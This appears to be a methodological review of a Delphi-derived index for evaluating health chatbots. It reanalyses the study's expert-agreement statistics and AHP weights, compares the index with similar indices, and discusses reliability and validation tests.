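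Liao and colleagues report a 100% response rate in both rounds, but also write that one expert did not respond in the second. They seem to have counted only 15 questionnaires as sent in that round. If they sent 16, the rate was 94%, which is still high. Even if the missing expert had given every item a 1, every mean would still have reached the 3.5 needed to pass, although some CVs would have exceeded the limit.

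### The rule and the team's decisions

The stated rule required an item to have a mean of at least 3.5 and a CV below 0.25. Liao and colleagues say they also considered expert feedback and group discussion, so they did not commit to applying the rule mechanically. In round one, all 44 items had means above 3.5 on all three ratings. Six items had a reported CV of 0.25 or more, always for feasibility, and the team kept all six for another round. It deleted seven other items that had met both thresholds.

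| Deleted item | Mean importance | Highest of its three CVs | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the chatbot's questions | 4.63 | 0.18 | Poor feasibility |
| Suitable number of exchanges | 4.31 | 0.22 | Poor feasibility |
| Range of diseases covered | 4.25 | 0.18 | Low importance and sensitivity |
| Use of medical terminology | 4.25 | 0.20 | Overlaps with accuracy of treatment recommendations |
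| Personalised treatment recommendations | 4.56 | 0.16 | Low evaluation value |
| Data and system security | 4.94 | 0.16 | Concerns the model, so not a main focus |
| Assessment of treatment risks | 4.94 | 0.12 | Overlaps with reasoning ability |

The numerical rule therefore decided nothing in round one. The team's discussion did, informed by 33 suggestions from 11 of the experts.

Overlap is a good reason to delete an item, and it can't be detected from ratings, because experts will rate two versions of the same criterion equally highly. Other reasons for deletion don't match the ratings well. The two items deleted for poor feasibility both had a mean feasibility of 4.19. The item on collecting complete information from the user had the same mean and was kept, as was the ability to diagnose complex diseases, which had a lower mean of 3.80.

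Data security and the assessment of treatment risks were among the five tertiary items with the highest mean importance. Security arguably needs a technical audit rather than a test of conversations, but the index still includes an item on whether the company has set up an ethics committee, which no conversation would show either. The second questionnaire left out the deleted items, so the panel never voted on their removal.

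Three of the six items reported as failing the rule passed it before their CVs were rounded to 0.25. The primary indicator on ethics and compliance had an SD of 1.02 and a mean of 4.13, which gives a CV of 0.247. The item on risk prevention had the same figures, and the item on updating medical knowledge had a CV of about 0.246. The rounding did no harm, because the team kept the items, and all six had feasibility CVs between 0.14 and 0.21 in round two.

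### How much the experts agreed

Liao and colleagues report values of Kendall's W between 0.13 and 0.20, all statistically significant, and conclude that there was a "high level of agreement". Converting W to an average correlation between experts requires the number of experts, which is the chi-square divided by the product of W and the degrees of freedom. For importance, this gives 124.39 ÷ (0.20 × 42) = 14.8 in round one and 66.77 ÷ (0.13 × 36) = 14.3 in round two. Allowing for the rounding of W, the only possible whole numbers are 15 experts in round one and 14 in round two.

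So W seems to leave out one expert in each round, apparently because that expert skipped one item and the software then dropped all of their ratings from the calculation. The published means support this explanation. In round one, the item on diagnosing complex diseases has a mean importance of 4.20. Sixteen whole-number ratings can average 4.19 or 4.25 but not 4.20, whereas 15 ratings adding up to 63 average exactly 4.20. In round two, the item on emotional identification has a mean of 4.21, which is possible with 14 ratings adding up to 59 but not with 15 ratings.

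The degrees of freedom also imply 43 and 37 items, but the tables list 44 and 38. User experience has only one secondary indicator, service quality experience, and their figures are identical in every column, so the team probably entered them as one item.

| Rating | W, round one | Average correlation | W, round two | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
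| Feasibility | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Sensitivity | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

If the 14 experts had ranked at random, W would average 0.07. Their actual W was higher, but even after seeing the round-one results, any two of them ordered the items by importance almost independently.

The experts did agree that nearly everything mattered. No item's mean importance was below 4.2 in either round, and in round two all but one of the 28 tertiary items averaged between 4.47 and 5.00. Their ratings also moved closer together, with the average SD of the importance ratings falling from 0.54 to 0.48 across the 27 tertiary items that appeared in both rounds. Liao and colleagues' claim of increasing convergence is therefore fair for the ratings. But agreement on the items' order of importance fell, though part of the fall may come from the change in the list.

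The panel's ratings support including these items much better than they support ranking them. Gu and Wang (2026) come closer to acknowledging this limitation in their own index in *Developing a Service Quality Index System for AI Health Care Chatbots*. Their panel of 20 reached a W of 0.339 in round two, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.30 between experts' rankings. They call this only a moderate level of consensus and warn that it limits the fine ranking of indicators. Their figures contain a similar puzzle, since the chi-squares imply about 11 experts in round one and 18 in round two instead of 20.

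### How comparisons become weights

If Liao and colleagues had weighted the three primary indicators in proportion to the round-two importance ratings, the weights would have been almost equal, at 34% for ethics and compliance, 34% for consultation capability and 32% for user experience. The published weights are 47.8%, 41.1% and 11.1%.

The difference comes from the *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), in which experts compare items two at a time. An answer of 1 means the two are equally important, 3 that one is moderately more important, and 9 that it is extremely more important. The reverse comparison gets the reciprocal. Comparing items in pairs forces experts to choose between items that they might otherwise all rate 5.

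Suppose an expert considers ethics twice as important as consultation and four times as important as user experience, and consultation three times as important as user experience. These invented answers fill a 3 by 3 table, in which each number is how many times as important the row is as the column.

| | Ethics | Consultation | Experience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 1 | 2 | 4 | 56% |
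| Consultation | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 32% |
| Experience | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 12% |

To get the weights, we multiply the three numbers in each row and take the cube root, which gives 2.00, 1.14 and 0.44. Dividing each by their sum, 3.58, gives the last column. (The original method uses a matrix calculation, but the result is the same for three items.)

The answers contradict each other slightly. If ethics is twice as important as consultation, and consultation three times as important as experience, ethics should be six times as important as experience, but the expert said four. The *consistency ratio* (CR) measures such contradictions. We multiply each column by its item's weight, add up each row and divide the row's total by the row's own weight. Here all three results are about 3.02, and this number is called λ. With n items and perfectly consistent answers, λ would equal n. Then

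CI = (λ − n) ÷ (n − 1)

CR = CI ÷ RI

CI is the consistency index, and RI is its average value for tables filled in at random, usually taken as 0.58 for three items. The example has a CI of 0.009, which gives a CR of 0.02, well below the usual limit of 0.1.

If the expert had called ethics and user experience equally important and left the other two answers unchanged, the CR would be 0.32, far over the limit. The organisers could show the expert the contradiction and ask again, or a program could change the answers until the CR is within the limit. The table shows, for each of two answers, the smallest whole-number change that would achieve this on its own.

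| What the program changes | Ethics | Consultation | Experience | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 37% | 22% | 0.32 |
| Ethics against experience, from 1 to 3 | 53% | 33% | 14% | 0.05 |
| Consultation against experience, from 3 to 1 | 41% | 26% | 33% | 0.05 |

Both repairs make the table acceptable, but one gives user experience 14% of the weight and the other gives it 33%. A program can also adjust every answer a little, which changes the weights less but still hides that the expert gave contradictory answers.

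Liao and colleagues write that their software, Yaahp, automatically adjusted the consistency ratios and that all of them were below 0.10, which they interpret as good consistency. After such an adjustment, though, a low ratio shows only that the program worked. They don't report how many tables failed before the adjustment, which answers the program changed or by how much. They also give only one weight per item, without the range across experts, so readers can't tell whether the 11.1% for user experience averages 15 similar opinions or very different ones.

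### From 0.4781 to a chatbot's score

The weight of 0.4781 means that losing 10 points on ethics and compliance lowers a chatbot's total by 4.8 points, while losing 10 on user experience lowers it by only 1.1.

Liao and colleagues conclude that evaluators should give priority to information security, medical compliance and risk management, but the ranking of the headings depends partly on where the team placed the tertiary items. Hallucination (0.0697) and the generation of factually incorrect information (0.0889) make up a third of the weight of ethics and compliance, and both are about whether the chatbot's answers are true. If the team had placed them under consultation capability, that heading would have had 57% of the total weight and ethics and compliance 32%. The experts might have answered differently with the items grouped that way. The two items also sound very similar, so an evaluator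 needs clear definitions to avoid penalising the same false statement twice.

Three other items under this heading concern an ethics committee, a disclaimer and privacy terms. A company could satisfy all three with paperwork. Together they make up 5.5% of the total, compared with 3.9% for the accuracy of the chatbot's reasoning about disease risks.

To see how the weights affect a comparison, suppose an evaluator scores two invented chatbots, X and Y, from 0 to 100 on each primary indicator. X is pleasant and knowledgeable but weak on compliance, while Y is strong on compliance but clumsy. The last two columns give each chatbot's total under the published weights and under weights proportional to the panel's importance ratings.

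| Chatbot | Consultation | Experience | Ethics | Published weights | Weights from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 85 | 85 | 70 | 77.8 | 79.9 |
| Y | 75 | 60 | 90 | 80.5 | 75.3 |

Y wins by 2.7 points with one set of weights, and X wins by 4.6 with the other, although both sets come from the same 15 people. If we lower the weight of ethics and split the removed weight between the other two in their published proportions, the order reverses once ethics falls below about 40%. An evaluator who uses the index to compare products should try several plausible sets of weights and report whether the winner changes.

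A weighted total also lets strengths compensate for dangerous failures. The item on emergency response has a weight of 0.0605, so a chatbot that scored zero on it and full marks on everything else would still score 94 out of 100. Changing the weights would not solve this, so evaluators need to set a minimum score on such items and fail any chatbot that falls below it, whatever its total.

Gu and Wang's index shows how much the weights depend on the framework. It has 17 secondary indicators, grouped under five headings adapted from SERVQUAL, a general model of service quality. Liao and colleagues used the same model, but only for their user experience items. Gu and Wang's panel gave 6.3% of the weight to noticing the user's emotions, compared with 1.1% for the nearest item in Liao and colleagues' index. Personalised responses received 6.4%, compared with 0.7% for a personalised communication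 style. Gu and Wang left out diagnostic accuracy because patients usually can't judge it. Both approaches are defensible for their purposes, but the same chatbot could do well on one index and badly on the other.

A third team, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2024), has scored real chatbots with criteria from a Delphi panel. In *Data Set and Benchmark (MedGPTEval) to Evaluate Responses From Large Language Models*, five experts revised the criteria until they agreed unanimously. Five doctors then scored three chatbots on 27 medical dialogues without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. The chatbots are now outdated, but the scores show how the point system worked.

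| Part of the score | Maximum | ChatGPT | ERNIE Bot | Dr PJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical capabilities | 8 | 6.30 | 5.63 | 6.25 |
| Social capabilities | 5 | 4.26 | 4.33 | 4.70 |
| Use of context | 3 | 2.85 | 2.59 | 3.00 |
| Total | 16 | 13.41 | 12.56 | 13.95 |

Dr PJ, a medical model from the Shanghai laboratory that led the study, had the highest overall score despite trailing ChatGPT on medical capabilities. That gap was so small that medical capabilities would have needed about 92% of the weight to put ChatGPT first. But a single item, social decorum, accounted for 0.26 of Dr PJ's 0.54 lead. The doctors scored it by counting friendly keywords, and it was worth up to two of the 16 points, as much as how informative the answers were.

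Xu and colleagues also set an answer's whole score for medical capabilities to 0 if it scored 0 for accuracy or logic. The weighted total has no such veto.

### Three tests after the consensus

Agreement among experts can settle which qualities an index should cover, but it can't show that the index measures them. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their index in real use and that it needs clearer thresholds and benchmarks. They still recommend it as the basis for assessing health chatbots throughout their life cycle, and hope it will become an industry framework. Gu and Wang call their index a "validated tool" in the abstract, but write in the limitations that users have yet to try it.

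If two trained people give the same real transcript very different scores, the index can't be used to compare chatbots, however many experts approved it. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) is a good model for checking this, although it concerns AI summaries of medical records instead of conversations. A team at the University of Wisconsin had nine specialists choose and define nine qualities over three rounds of a "semi-Delphi". The team then trained seven doctors on example cases, and the doctors made 779 evaluations of summaries of real patients' notes, taking a median of about ten minutes each.

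The team reports an intraclass correlation of 0.867, which it calls high reliability. That figure is for the average score of a group of raters, and a single rater is less reliable. For the five main raters, the formula that links the correlation between two experts to the reliability of a panel's average gives a single-rater reliability of about 0.57. This is close to the team's Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575, another measure of agreement between individual raters. If a hospital has one doctor score each summary, the relevant reliability is about 0.57.

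Agreement also varied greatly between the nine qualities. Alpha was 0.77 for whether the summary cited its sources, 0.39 for accuracy and 0.15 for comprehensibility. Nearly all the summaries were easy to understand, so the raters had few differences to agree on. Bunched ratings lower Kendall's W in the same way.

Doctors who score chatbots' answers to patients show the same pattern. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters scored 252 answers about diabetic kidney disease. Single-rater reliability was 0.84 on DISCERN, a structured checklist for health information, 0.65 for accuracy and 0.55 for empathy. In *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, which covers a rare nervous system disease, three raters reached 0.64 for accuracy and 0.54 for "humanity". Answers to prepared questions are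 also easier to score than long conversations. Several items in the health chatbot index, such as perceived safety and emotional identification, depend on impressions and probably need several scorers for each transcript.

Averaging several narrow judgements also helps raters agree. In *Reliability, Quality, and Readability of Freely Available Large Language Models*, two raters agreed better on an eight-item version of DISCERN than on a single overall grade. The researchers explain that a rater's quirks partly cancel out over eight items.

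The people who wrote the criteria should not do the scoring, because they share an understanding that the written definitions may not convey. For *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, a panel reduced 43 criteria to 12, and five doctors who had not helped develop them then scored 20 hospital discharge letters. A chatbot team could do the same with 50 to 100 real conversations, once users have consented and the team has removed their names.

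Some teams hope to replace human scorers with language models. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* uses GPT-4o to apply written rating scales to AI test questions and reports high agreement with human ratings. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* compares language models with human evaluators on the Wisconsin qualities. Such a comparison requires reliable human scores, so automation doesn't remove the need for this test.

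The Wisconsin team tested whether the index separates better systems from worse ones by comparing summaries that GPT-4o wrote from sound instructions with summaries that two weaker models wrote under instructions to make mistakes. The scores differed clearly (p < 0.001). This test is necessary but easy, since buyers rarely choose between a careful system and one instructed to make mistakes.

Products on sale are harder to tell apart. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* used a related ten-item instrument to compare seven programs that write up medical consultations. Five had median scores of at least 45.5 out of 50, and the other two scored notably lower. Scores like these can identify poor products but are weak grounds for ranking the good ones. Liao and colleagues' panel rated nearly every item's sensitivity highly, but those ratings are predictions. Scoring several chatbots would show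 which items tell them apart. An item on which every chatbot gets full marks might still be useful as a minimum requirement, but its weight would not affect the ranking.

**Do higher scores go with better outcomes?** Neither the Wisconsin team nor Xu and colleagues tested this. The Wisconsin study doesn't show, for example, whether doctors who read higher-scoring summaries make fewer mistakes. For a health chatbot, the outcomes might be whether people with urgent symptoms sought help in time, whether others avoided needless visits, and whether users understood the advice.

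This test is difficult because a few chatbots give only a few points to compare. A team would do better to score individual conversations and follow up with the users, with their consent. It could then check whether the weighted total predicts outcomes better than a simple average of the items. If it doesn't, the weights add nothing to the prediction. If some items predict harm much more strongly than others, the team would have evidence about the weights that doesn't rely on expert opinion.

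The weights for accuracy, complete questioning and emergency response depend largely on what happens to patients, and a panel can only guess at that until somebody measures it. The weight for privacy would remain a value judgement even with those measurements.
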